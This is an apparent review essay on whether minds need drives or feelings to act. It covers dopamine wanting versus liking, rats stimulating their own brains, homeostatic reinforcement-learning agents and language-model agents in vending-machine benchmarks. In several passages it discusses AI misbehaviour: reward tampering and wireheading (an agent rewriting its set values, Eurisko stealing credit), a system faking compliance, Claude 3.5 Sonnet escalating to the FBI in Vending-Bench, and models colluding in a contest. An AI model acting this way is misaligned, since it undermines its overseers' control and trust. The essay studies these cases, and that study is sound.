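The neuroscientist Kent Berridge calls the two parts *wanting* and *liking*. Wanting drives an animal towards something, and liking is the pleasure of having it. They usually go together, but someone watching videos late at night may want the next one without having enjoyed the last few. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, put both words in quotation marks because they mean underlying brain processes. These processes normally produce conscious desire and pleasure, but in their view can also occur without either.

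### Measuring liking from facial reactions

Most measures of reward record wanting. A researcher can observe how much an animal eats, which food it picks or how often it presses a lever, but in each case the animal has to go and get something. Researchers used to infer liking from these measures because they assumed that animals want things as much as they like them.

Berridge measures liking from facial reactions to taste instead. Human babies react differently to sweet and bitter on the day they are born. Rats respond to sugar by sticking out their tongues rhythmically and licking their paws, and to bitter quinine by gaping and rubbing their chins. The researcher runs a millilitre of liquid into the rat's mouth through a tube over one minute, so the rat doesn't have to seek it, then counts the reactions in slow-motion film shot from below. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026)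 uses almost the same procedure to map where in the brain drugs such as opioids increase the reaction to sugar.

### Rats and mice without dopamine

In the 1980s the leading theory was that dopamine produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. If that were right, rats that lost their dopamine should stop enjoying sugar. Berridge and Robinson gave 28 rats a toxin that kills dopamine neurons. Most of the rats stopped eating and would have starved with food in front of them, so the researchers fed them through a stomach tube. Twelve refused all food until the first taste tests were over.

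On average, these 12 rats had lost 90% of the dopamine in the neostriatum and 74% in the nucleus accumbens, two regions normally rich in dopamine. Eight had lost more than 98% in the neostriatum, and three of those had lost more than 99% in both regions. Yet the rats reacted to sugar much as healthy rats did, and more to a strong solution than to a weak one. They also gaped as usual in response to quinine.

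Berridge and Robinson tested whether these reactions were mere reflexes. A rat still licks at sugar and gapes at quinine after a surgeon has cut the connection between its brainstem and its forebrain, which includes the cortex and most of the structures beneath it. They gave the dopamine-depleted rats a new sweet drink and then an injection that made them ill. After three rounds, the rats gaped at the drink. A rat with a disconnected forebrain can't learn to do this, so the dopamine-depleted rats were still using their forebrains to evaluate the taste.

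In another test, the sedative diazepam increased positive reactions to sugar in both depleted and healthy rats. In the three most depleted rats, these reactions rose from about 5 to about 14, but the group was too small for this change to be statistically significant. One of the three also kept reacting positively to the drink that had made it ill, although all three had begun to gape at it.

Zhou and Palmiter (1995), in *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*, used genetics instead of a toxin, breeding mice whose dopamine neurons could not make dopamine. A few weeks after birth, the mice became inactive and stopped feeding. L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine, got them moving within minutes, and they then ate more than ordinary mice. Palmiter (2008), in *Dopamine Signaling in the Dorsal Striatum Is Essential for Motivated Behaviors*, reports that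 untreated mice starve by four weeks of age, while a daily dose restores activity and feeding for about ten hours. Researchers can therefore study the same mouse with and without dopamine.

Cannon and Palmiter (2003), in *Reward without dopamine*, offered such mice sugar water and plain water while they had no dopamine. The mice preferred the sugar water. They also preferred saccharin, which has no calories, so they weren't choosing only for energy. They had fewer bouts of drinking than ordinary mice, but in each bout they licked faster and for longer. Even young mice that had never eaten with dopamine in their brains preferred sugar.

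So these mice could still choose, but their main difficulty was starting to act. This makes it hard to simply equate dopamine with wanting, since picking the sweeter drink seems to involve wanting it more. Cannon and Palmiter suggest that the mice have a general problem with goal-directed behaviour, not limited to rewards.

### Other explanations of the dopamine results

Animals without dopamine have trouble moving, as people with Parkinson's disease do, and that alone might explain why they starve. But Berridge and Robinson point out that depleted rats can still walk, chew, swallow and groom themselves. *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* (Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues, 2006) tested the movement explanation in the mice that could not make dopamine. The mice had to learn which of two levers delivered food. They learned as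 well as ordinary mice when given L-DOPA, but showed no preference for the correct lever when given caffeine, which is known to make them move and feed.

Other researchers think dopamine may play some part in pleasure. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* (2024) describes experiments in which drugs that block dopamine made rats lick sugar water in shorter bursts. Rats do the same when the sugar water is weaker, so the drugs may have made it less enjoyable. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* (2015) argues that licking partly measures wanting, because a rat has to approach the spout and choose to drink. Cannon and Palmiter's results also count against the idea that blocking dopamine reduces enjoyment, because their mice had no dopamine and licked in longer bouts than usual.

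Another account is that dopamine controls how much effort an animal will make. *Putting desire on a budget* (2012) describes work by John Salamone and colleagues, who found that changing an animal's dopamine doesn't alter which food it prefers when both are free. If the better food requires work, an animal with more dopamine will work harder for it. This fits the mice that preferred sugar but seldom went to drink it. Dopamine may make the food attractive or make the effort seem worthwhile, but the distinction matters little for the question of whether a mind needs pleasure to act.

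Recent recordings show that dopamine does respond to how good a taste is. *Dopamine activity encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus* (2025) measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens while rats received sugar or quinine through a tube in the mouth. In a random pairing of one sugar trial with one quinine trial, the dopamine response would be higher for the sugar about 81% of the time. The response to a taste also changes when the rat learns to dislike it. These results suggest that dopamine is more closely connected with liking than a strict division between wanting and liking implies. They don't show that dopamine produces pleasure, because a signal can carry information about pleasure without producing it, and rats depleted of dopamine still changed their reactions to a taste that had made them ill.

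### Wanting more without liking more

Berridge and Robinson's rat experiments show that pleasure is not enough to produce motivation. An experiment has to produce wanting without liking to show that motivation doesn't need pleasure.

Berridge and Elliot Valenstein made rats eat avidly by passing a current through their lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in feeding. The current didn't increase the rats' positive reactions to taste and, if anything, made them show more disgust. In *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*, Peciña and colleagues (2003) studied mice with 70% more dopamine than usual in the gaps between their neurons. These mice were keener to get a sweet reward but didn't react more positively to the taste of sugar.

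| Change to the brain | Eating or seeking food | Facial reactions to sweet tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Near-total loss of dopamine | Stops | Normal |
| 70% more dopamine | Increases | No more positive |
| Current in the lateral hypothalamus | Increases | No more positive, or more disgust |
| Morphine in part of the nucleus accumbens | Increases | More positive |
| Damage to the ventral pallidum | Stops | Disgust |

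The hypothalamus experiment is the best evidence here that an animal can pursue something without enjoying it more. The mice with extra dopamine still liked sugar, so they show only that wanting can increase without liking increasing too.

### Rats that stimulate their own brains

Paul Brand's patients switched off an artificial pain signal when it got in their way, and rats do something similar with reward. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported that rats will work to send an electric current into parts of their own brains. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), Olds discovered this when he was giving a rat brief shocks through an electrode in its brain and noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last one.

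Olds then gave rats a pedal that controlled the current. When the pedal did nothing, a rat stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, largely because it was in the way, and about five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal delivered the current, the rat pressed it at least 200 times in the first hour. Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain* reports that some of Olds's rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour.

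In 1965, researchers in two studies gave hungry rats a choice between food and brain stimulation. Routtenberg and Lindy let rats press for either one during a short daily session, and some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus chose the current so often that they starved. Spies also found that rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus preferred stimulation to food, even after long periods without eating, but rats with electrodes elsewhere did not. Timing matters too, because when Valenstein and Beer let rats stimulate themselves at any hour for weeks in 1964, with food always available, the rats ate enough to maintain their weight.

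The starving rats were wireheading, like the idealised agents that tamper with their own observations. Natural selection gave rats a reward system that normally leads them to eat, but it didn't make them care whether a reward came from food. Most rats leave their reward signal alone only because they can't reach it. People have found ways to tamper with theirs using drugs. So copying the evolved drives into an AI would not guarantee that it left its reward signal alone, especially if it could alter its own code.

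Valenstein and Beer's experiment with rats suggests that having several drives can limit the damage, because hunger can eventually pull an animal away from the lever. An AI with one goal would have no competing drive to interrupt it. But some of Routtenberg and Lindy's rats starved anyway, so this protection is weak.

### What animals do without a cortex

If drives depended on reasoning, removing the cortex should remove them. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* reports that rats without a working forebrain still make the usual facial expressions at sweet tastes, as do infants with anencephaly, who are born without most of the forebrain. But such rats don't look for food and react only to what is put in their mouths.

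Rats that lose only the cortex do much better. Björn Merker's 2007 review, *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, describes rats that lost theirs soon after birth. They eat, groom, climb, play and mate, and the females can raise pups, though less skilfully than intact rats. These rats must get their drives from other parts of the brain, as Hawkins and Byrnes would expect.

This doesn't show that the cortex has no motives of its own, because other regions may be able to manage without it. A rat without a cortex is also nearly the reverse of a purely rational mind, since it has drives but not much reasoning. A surgeon can't make the opposite animal by removing everything except the cortex, because the cortex needs the rest of the brain to stay awake.

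### Does motivation need any feeling?

Chalmers cites the separation of wanting from liking when he argues that a philosophical Vulcan could act. The experiments support him on pleasure, though all these animals had some capacity for it. But affect also includes unpleasant feeling. A rat that eats while the current is on might be relieving an unpleasant urge, much as you scratch an itch, and that urge would remain even if eating gave no pleasure.

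We can't conclude that motivation needs no feeling without knowing which of these states are conscious, and a rat's facial expressions are poor evidence of that. Infants missing most of the forebrain make the same expressions in response to sugar as other infants. Either they consciously enjoy it, as Merker's view of the brainstem might allow, or the expressions can occur without conscious pleasure. If they can, the expressions of the dopamine-depleted rats don't show that the rats enjoyed anything.

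People can describe what they feel. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reports that people with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, gave normal ratings of how much they liked sugar and milkshakes, even when they were apathetic about them. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward but not how much they say they like it. So the split between wanting and liking extends to conscious experience in people. But the feeling of wanting declined along with motivation in these studies, so they can't show that motivation works without that feeling.

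A better test needs people who pursue something without feeling that they want it. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. The users felt no effect from either and said both were worthless. They often insisted they had tried the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Opioid users likewise worked for a dose of morphine that they said was a placebo, although they wouldn't work for a real placebo. In another experiment, researchers flashed happy or angry faces too briefly for people to notice. The faces changed how much people wanted a drink, but people didn't notice any change in their feelings.

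These results are good evidence that something a person can't feel can steer a choice, but weaker evidence that a whole motive can be unconscious. The cocaine users knew they were in a drug experiment and may have pressed the buttons consciously hoping to get cocaine, while an unconscious process only made them favour one button. They might also have had a faint feeling and overlooked it, or forgotten it before anyone asked.

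Suri uses a much simpler animal, the worm *C. elegans*. A hungry worm is more willing to cross an unpleasant barrier to reach food, but Suri doubts that its 302 neurons produce anything like the human feeling of motivation. He suggests that in people, one brain process produces both the action and the feeling. Even if the worm does feel something, that feeling may not be what makes it cross. Hunger could lower the threshold at which the smell of food makes the worm move forward, and an engineer could build that mechanism into a machine without knowing whether the worm feels hungry.

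## Simulated agents with and without built-in needs

If hunger in a worm is only a lowered threshold, an engineer could give a machine something similar, and researchers have built many simulated agents with such needs. A programmer can also build the same agent with and without a need, a comparison that surgery on rats doesn't allow. This would be a good test of whether a mind needs built-in drives to stay active, but most researchers designed their experiments to answer other questions.

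### How a need becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a programmer usually chooses the reward. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) instead derives the reward from the state of the body.

1. The body has a set value for each quantity it regulates, such as water or temperature.
2. The *drive* measures how far the body is from its set values.
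3. The reward for an action is the amount by which the action reduces the drive.

Suppose the set value for water is 10 and the drive is the square of the water level's distance from it. The table compares the reward an animal gets from drinking 3 units with the reward for an agent that always gets 1 per unit.

| Water before | Water after | Fall in drive | Reward of 1 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
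| 2 | 5 | 64 − 25 = 39 | 3 |
| 6 | 9 | 16 − 1 = 15 | 3 |
| 10 | 13 | 0 − 9 = −9 | 3 |

The same drink is more rewarding to a thirstier animal, and drinking too much is punished. The agent with the simpler reward never has a reason to stop drinking.

Squaring the distance also makes the animal cautious. At level 6, a guaranteed drink of 2 units earns a reward of 16 − 4 = 12. A gamble with an equal chance of 4 units or nothing earns 16 or 0, which averages 8, so the animal prefers the guaranteed drink even though the average amount of water is the same.

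When an animal has several needs, one need can reduce the reward for meeting another. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of water and 4 units short of food. Its straight-line distance from its set values is 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². Drinking 3 units of water reduces the distance to 4, which gives a reward of 1. If the animal weren't hungry, the same drink would reduce the distance from 3 to 0 and give a reward of 3. Keramati and Gutkin connect this effect with evidence that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

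### What Keramati and Gutkin proved

Their main theorem is that an agent which collects as much reward as possible also keeps its body as close as possible to its set values, provided that later rewards count for less. Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive one step later, and so on. The agent's total reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Collecting the terms gives

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

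The agent can't change D₀, so it can increase its total only by keeping the later drives small.

The discount factor γ has to be less than 1, because otherwise the total reward depends only on the agent's starting and final drive. For example, one agent's drive falls from 16 to 0 and stays there. Another's rises from 16 to 100, stays there for a step, and then falls to 0. Without discounting, both earn 16, although the second may have nearly died. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first still earns 16 but the second earns −84 + 0 + 81 = −3.

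The theorem is about the stability of a body with given set values, so it doesn't show that an agent able to change those values would leave them alone. It also assumes that the reward reflects what happens in the body, and in animals it often doesn't. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not a key that sent the same amount straight to their stomachs. They suggest that the brain estimates the value of a drink from its taste, since digestion would take too long. This estimate can be wrong, as when an animal likes saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no energy.

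One objection in the paper's peer reviews, which eLife published, was that people often overeat and take drugs, and neither keeps the body near its set values. Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a bonus for delicious food. Suppose the set value is 10, the bonus is 2 and each mouthful adds 1 unit. At level 10, another mouthful gives a reward of 0 − 1 + 2 = 1, so an agent that considers only the next mouthful eats it. At level 11, the next one gives 1 − 4 + 2 = −1, so the agent stops one unit above the set value. This is a reasonable description of overeating, but a large enough bonus would fit almost any amount of it.

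Keramati and Gutkin also simulated how agents might learn about deadly risks. They started 100,000 agents 30 units from the set value, with no idea which direction was better. Each agent moved one unit at a time, and in 1,500 steps none got more than 61 units from the set value. An agent choosing at random has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking ten steps in a row in the wrong direction. Whenever it turns back, it is less likely to go the wrong way again, because it has already been punished for doing so. An animal could learn to avoid freezing this way, since cold comes on gradually, but it would need another way to learn about cliffs.

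### Agents that have to feed themselves

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, gave needs to a simulated four-legged animal with eight joints. It needs two nutrients, red and blue, which it gets by walking up to coloured balls. In the basic version, each nutrient has a target level of 0 and falls by 0.00015 at every step, and each ball adds 0.1. The animal dies if either nutrient goes below −1 or above 1, so if it began with both at 0 and did nothing, it would die after about 6,700 steps.

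The animal was rewarded for reducing its squared distance from the set values, with small deductions for effort and bad posture. It learned to walk, find food and choose the colour of food it was short of. Altering its metabolism also reproduced three ways in which real animals such as locusts compromise when their food contains the wrong balance of nutrients. As the weight on one nutrient rose to as much as 16 times that on the other, the animal regulated the other less and less closely.

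So a few simple needs can produce quite complicated behaviour. But this animal stays busy because its nutrients keep draining away. If they stayed at their set values, eating would only bring a punishment and moving would take effort, so the animal would do best to stand still. The experiment also isn't a strong test of lasting goals, because the researchers stopped the animal's learning before they measured its diet.

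They also didn't compare it with an animal that had no needs. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) mentions a closer comparison in earlier work by Yoshida's group, where a simple reward for capturing food did not make an agent regulate its internal state. You would expect this from the table of drinks. The agent did what its reward favoured, and failed only at regulating its internal state, which it had not been rewarded for.

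*Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida et al., 2021) compared several ways of turning needs into rewards and found that rewarding a fall in drive worked best. Every agent tested had needs, so the comparison can't show whether an agent could do without them.

### A network that depends on what it recognises

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) object that needs in most simulations are just numbers with a label. In their experiment, a network can lose its ability to learn.

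The network classifies handwritten digits. Digits from 5 to 9 can raise its *learning rate*, which controls how much it changes after each example, and digits from 0 to 4 can lower it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network chooses whether to accept the current digit's effect. It tests one simulated copy of itself at the present learning rate and another at the new rate, using the most recent images, and accepts the change if the second copy does better. If it mistakes a 2 for a 7, it will wrongly predict that the digit would raise its learning rate.

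Man and colleagues also repeatedly swapped labels, so that images of 0 might count as 9 and images of 9 as 0. Without swaps, a network with a constant learning rate was slightly more accurate than the network with built-in needs. With a swap every 100 images, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, while the network with needs continued to improve. A third network, whose learning rate drifted at random, gave very erratic results.

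Neither rival could adjust its learning rate sensibly, so this wasn't a fair test of whether vulnerability helps. A better rival would try both a higher and a lower rate on its recent images and keep whichever worked best, regardless of the digit shown. It would have the same information as the network with needs and more freedom to use it. It might well do better, in which case the benefit would come from the self-test and the need would only hinder it. Man and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their network with standard methods for adjusting the learning rate. They argue that methods that build on past changes are poorly suited to a shifting task, but they could have tested this.

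### What a fair comparison would involve

In newer simulations, agents with built-in needs show more sophisticated behavior. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) describes agents that try to meet their needs with as little movement as possible and learn to plan ahead when resources are scarce. Yoshida (2025) tested whether a memory of its internal state would help an agent learn how to learn, in a task where it had to keep that state steady by choosing between options with changing payoffs. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, propose homeostatic reinforcement learning as a general framework for describing living agents.

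*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* also discusses agents made of several sub-agents, each with its own need, that compete over what to do next. In 2023, Zack Dulberg and colleagues compared such an agent with a single learner that handled all the needs together, and the divided agent did better. The study was a fair test of two ways of organising needs, but it again included no agent without needs.

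A fair comparison for Yoshida's four-legged animal would be one with the same body, senses and training, but rewarded only for a task such as carrying boxes. It would still have to eat to stay alive and do the task. If it learned to feed itself, self-care could come from an outside goal, as Omohundro's argument predicts. Something similar seems to happen in the iCub robot. *Artificial Emotion* reports that versions of iCub with battery sensors move more cautiously as their power runs down, because an empty battery would prevent them from finishing their tasks. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't come from a controlled comparison.

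DeepMind's Atari program is enough to refute the claim that no agent can stay active without bodily needs, even without the example of the box-carrying animal. The program kept playing for points, though it had no hunger and nothing to keep in balance. But it did have a reward, which somebody had built in. The remaining disagreement is whether a reward for points, boxes or money would be enough for an agent with much broader abilities.

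### Drives that fail by themselves

One advantage of curiosity as a drive for an AI without evolved drives is that it doesn't require a body. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari games, and rewarded them only for encountering things they had failed to predict. The agents learned to play many of the games quite well. Even without any fear of death, they often learned to avoid losing a life, because that would send them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

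The researchers then put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent change the channel. This agent also received a reward for reaching the end of the maze, but it learned the way there far more slowly with the television present.

For example, suppose the reward is the square of the agent's error in predicting what it will see. The agent might earn 1 on its first visit to a new corridor, then 0.5, 0.25 and so on as its predictions improve, so its total stays below 2 however often it goes back. Suppose also that a screen shows 0 or 1 at random. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the agent earns 0.25 at every step for as long as it watches, and after eight steps it has earned more than it ever could from the corridor.

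The agent in front of the television stays active and has a lasting goal, but its activity is useless, rather like Byrnes's imagined mind studying the shapes of clouds. Later in 2018, Burda and other colleagues developed a measure of novelty that is less vulnerable to random events, so not every form of curiosity is equally prone to this failure.

Some researchers have tried the opposite drive, rewarding agents for avoiding surprise. Robohub's *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* argues that the real world already supplies plenty of novelty, and that keeping things steady is the harder problem. In its example, the reward could lead an agent to build a house because the weather affects it less indoors. But in a calmer world, the same agent might do best by sitting in a dark room. Keramati and Gutkin's theory suggests a remedy. They treat the drive as a kind of surprise, and define a surprising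 state as one that members of the species rarely occupy. Starvation is surprising in that sense even in a quiet room, so a hungry animal would have a reason to leave.

In Lenat's Eurisko, the problem was instead a rule that raised its own score by getting itself credited with other rules' discoveries. At first Lenat couldn't work out why the rule scored so well.

A homeostatic agent could also raise its own score if it had access to its set values. With its water level at 6, it could change the set value from 10 to 6. Its drive would fall from 16 to 0, so it would earn 16, compared with 15 for drinking. Then it would stop looking for water and die of thirst. Yoshida's four-legged animal can't do this, because its body and its set values are outside its control, so the experiment doesn't test whether its reward would stay intact.

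Lenat dealt with Eurisko's rule by locking some of the code. Waser quotes Yudkowsky's objection that sealing off an AI's goals won't work in the long run. Yudkowsky preferred to give the AI one supreme goal, friendliness, which it would then act to preserve. Waser replies that this works only if the goal doesn't contradict itself and can't be replaced by accident or malice. Both objections are reasonable, so neither method is guaranteed to work.

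### MetaMo and its stability guarantee

MetaMo, by Lian and Goertzel, is a mathematical design for an AI's motivation. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) adapts it for a chatbot. The chatbot would need to be competent, reduce uncertainty, stay within ethical limits and get on well with the user, rather than find food and water. Each need has a target range, so the chatbot wouldn't try to comfort people for ever. Other settings, such as arousal and focus, affect how it thinks. Its two higher goals, to preserve its identity and to explore and change, pull in opposite directions.

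The guarantee is a condition on how the chatbot's motivation changes:

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y) + ε, where c < 1

Here x and y are two possible states of the chatbot's motivation, F turns each state into the next one, and d is the distance between states. If c is 0.5 and ε is 0, two copies of the chatbot that start 8 units apart will be at most 4 apart after one step, then 2, then 1, as long as they face the same situations. If ε is 1, the maximum distance falls towards 2 instead of 0. A small disturbance therefore can't grow into a large and permanent change.

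This would be a useful property, but it is a weak kind of stability. A chatbot whose motivation always returned to "do nothing" would satisfy the condition, so the condition doesn't ensure that a mind stays active. It doesn't protect the original goals either. The state includes the chatbot's goals, so if one copy started with the goal of curing cancer and another with the goal of making paperclips, the same experiences would bring their goals close together, and at least one copy would lose most of its original goal.

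Mikeda and Goertzel state this condition as a requirement and don't prove that their chatbot would meet it. They say that the mathematical link between the guarantee and the way the chatbot scores its actions is incomplete. Their design does include a part that slows changes down:

new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × target state

If α is 0.1, the chatbot's state moves a tenth of the way towards the target at each step. This makes changes gradual but doesn't by itself limit how large they become. For example, if the target were always twice the present state, a state of 1 would become 1.1, then 1.21, and would pass 100 after 49 steps.

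Mikeda and Goertzel report no experiments, but they work through two hypothetical examples. In one, a distressed student starts a conversation, and the system chooses to offer sympathy and then a breathing exercise. They describe their work as a partly formal design, not a finished system. They also worry that such a system could learn to pretend to comply while pursuing something else, and they recommend recording its states and actions so that people can check them.

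### Whether an AI needs artificial emotion

The survey *Artificial Emotion* defines artificial emotion as any emotion-like state that affects how an AI learns and decides, and notes that the term doesn't imply the AI feels anything in a human way. It describes a dispute about whether AI needs such states.

Critics say emotion can get in the way. In one experiment, people found a robot more personable when it apologised and showed emotion while helping with an assembly task, but the work took much longer. Supporters quote Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who thought the real question was whether machines could be intelligent without any emotion. They also cite LeCun, whose design for autonomous machines includes equivalents of emotion.

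Much of this disagreement depends on how broadly one defines "emotion". If any signal that ranks situations counts, every reinforcement learner already has emotions and the supporters are right by definition. If emotion has to involve something more, such as a mood that affects memory and attention, the supporters need evidence that the extra part helps.

The survey reports that a memory system that stored information about emotion alongside each item scored 51.1% on one test and 89.3% on another, while versions without this information scored 46.1% and 80.0%. Most of the homeostatic experiments lack this kind of comparison. But the tests were about recognising human emotions, where such information is obviously useful, so the result is little evidence about whether an AI needs emotion to pursue goals.

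The survey argues that narrow tools don't need artificial emotion but that a highly autonomous general AI probably does. It rates homeostatic drives in AI as "absent". That seems too harsh, because Yoshida's simulated animal senses its own nutrients and learns to keep itself alive, though nobody has shown such drives working in a general-purpose AI.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* argues instead that staying alive is just one very difficult, long-lasting goal, and that a sufficiently complex goal in a digital world could serve the same purpose. The simulations are compatible with this view, since none of them compared a homeostatic agent with one that had an equally demanding goal of another kind.

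### A signal and a feeling

Man and colleagues describe feelings as the way a body's condition shows up in a mind. They hope that a machine with something like homeostasis could have a "feeling-like device" to guide it. A signal does guide their network, but the experiment measured only how accurately the network named digits.

Mikeda and Goertzel use the word "feeling" for a summary of their chatbot's needs and settings before it acts, with labels such as "concern" or "curiosity". They say they are interested in how the system works, not in what it might experience. McDermott's warning about wishful mnemonics is relevant here, because the chatbot would behave the same way if they replaced "concern" with "state 14" throughout the program.

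Borotschnig (2025), in *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness*, tries to separate emotion from consciousness. He designs a controller in which unmet needs and memories of similar situations together produce an emotion-like state that influences what the system does. He leaves out features that major theories associate with consciousness, such as a shared workspace that makes information available throughout the system, or a representation of its own internal states. The program could display "fear = 0.8" on a screen, but it couldn't use that report in its decisions.

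Borotschnig doesn't claim to have proved that such a system would feel nothing, since the theories might be wrong. His design shows only that emotion-like control doesn't require the features on his list. A homeostatic agent might also be a philosophical Vulcan, or a zombie with no experience at all, or it might feel thirsty. In each case, the fall in drive from 16 to 1 would produce the same reward of 15 and lead to the same behaviour. These simulations can therefore test whether a regulating signal works, but not whether anything feels it.

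## How stable the goals of language models have proved

A simulated animal that looks for red and blue food has only a few options. Language models write software, trade in simulated markets and run imaginary shops for months of simulated time, so they are much closer to the general-purpose mind that worried Gros. They also didn't evolve as animals did. If a mind without hunger, fear or a wish for status inevitably became idle or drifted from its goals, we might expect language models to do so.

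Language models are an imperfect test of whether a mind without evolved drives would be stable, because they learned from the writing of people who have those drives. Developers also train a model to answer as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant, and the same network can produce other characters if a conversation leads it to. Heylighen thinks language models have no goals of their own, because their goals come from users' prompts. Researchers can still measure whether a model keeps a goal it has been given.

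### Whether they stay active

A language model produces text only when a program sends it text, rather like the patients who act only when somebody prompts them. To turn it into an agent, developers run it in a loop, which supplies part of the agent's activity. In each cycle, a program sends the model its task and a record of events so far, the model picks an action, and the program carries out the action and reports the result.

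In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested how long such agents could run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. It had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and keep the machine full. It could see only the latest 30,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), but it could keep notes. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. If the model wrote something without taking an action, it received an automatic message to keep going. Each model had five runs, and one person played once for comparison.

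| | Average final worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |

On average, every model stopped selling before the end of the run. For long stretches, o3-mini did little except wait for the next day. The transcripts suggest that at least one case had a cause other than the inertness that critics of pure reason predict, although the behaviour looks similar.

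In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, of about 18 simulated days, the model tried to restock the machine before its order had arrived. It also misread the rules and treated ten days without sales as the end of the business. It searched for emergency contacts, wrote urgent emails to an "Executive Team" and announced that it was closing the business. When it kept being charged the $2 fee, it tried to contact the FBI.

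The agent stopped because it misunderstood its situation, not because it had nothing to want, and every later step made sense only given that misunderstanding. Its emails read like those of an office worker in a crisis, so the model probably learned to escalate that way from human writing. Simple memory loss is a less likely explanation, because Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the failures and when the model's 30,000-token context window filled up. But a model can use memory badly without losing it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, wrote itself a long summary every day and never reread any of them.

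Later models have done much better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a full simulated year and includes suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) reported on a contest in which three models ran competing machines for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, though the rules had changed, so this sum isn't comparable with the earlier ones. Agents can now trade for a simulated year, yet nothing suggests that developers gave their models anything like hunger between 2025 and 2026. This makes it hard to attribute the early breakdowns to missing drives.

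Language models are still not especially good at running vending machines. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five models on a network of machines that share a warehouse, where each visit to refill a machine takes time and money. Four of the five did worse than a program that followed fixed rules for managing stock. That program has no drives either, so the models' poor results seem to come from a lack of skill rather than a lack of drives.

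### Whether their choices are consistent

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of imagined outcomes and asked which they preferred. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would be counted as indifferent.

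The models were then tested for circular preferences among sets of three outcomes, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Tossing a coin for each comparison would produce a circle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. The rate fell as models became more capable, and was below 1% in the largest models.

Models don't always give the same answer twice, so Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of each outcome varies around an average. The chance that a model prefers x to y is then

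P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a given value. If the parrot has an average utility of 1 and a goldfish 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. The formula fitted larger models better. Like Yu's patients, a model can waver between two options without having circular preferences.

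So systems with no evolved drives can rank hundreds of outcomes fairly consistently. The ranking may well come from the people who wrote their training text, which would fit the paper's finding that larger models have more similar preferences.

But these were answers to questions rather than actions. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer they had ranked highest a little over 60% of the time. GPT-4o's choices also implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny any such preference if asked directly. A model's answers to one kind of question can therefore form a consistent ranking but conflict with its answers to another kind.

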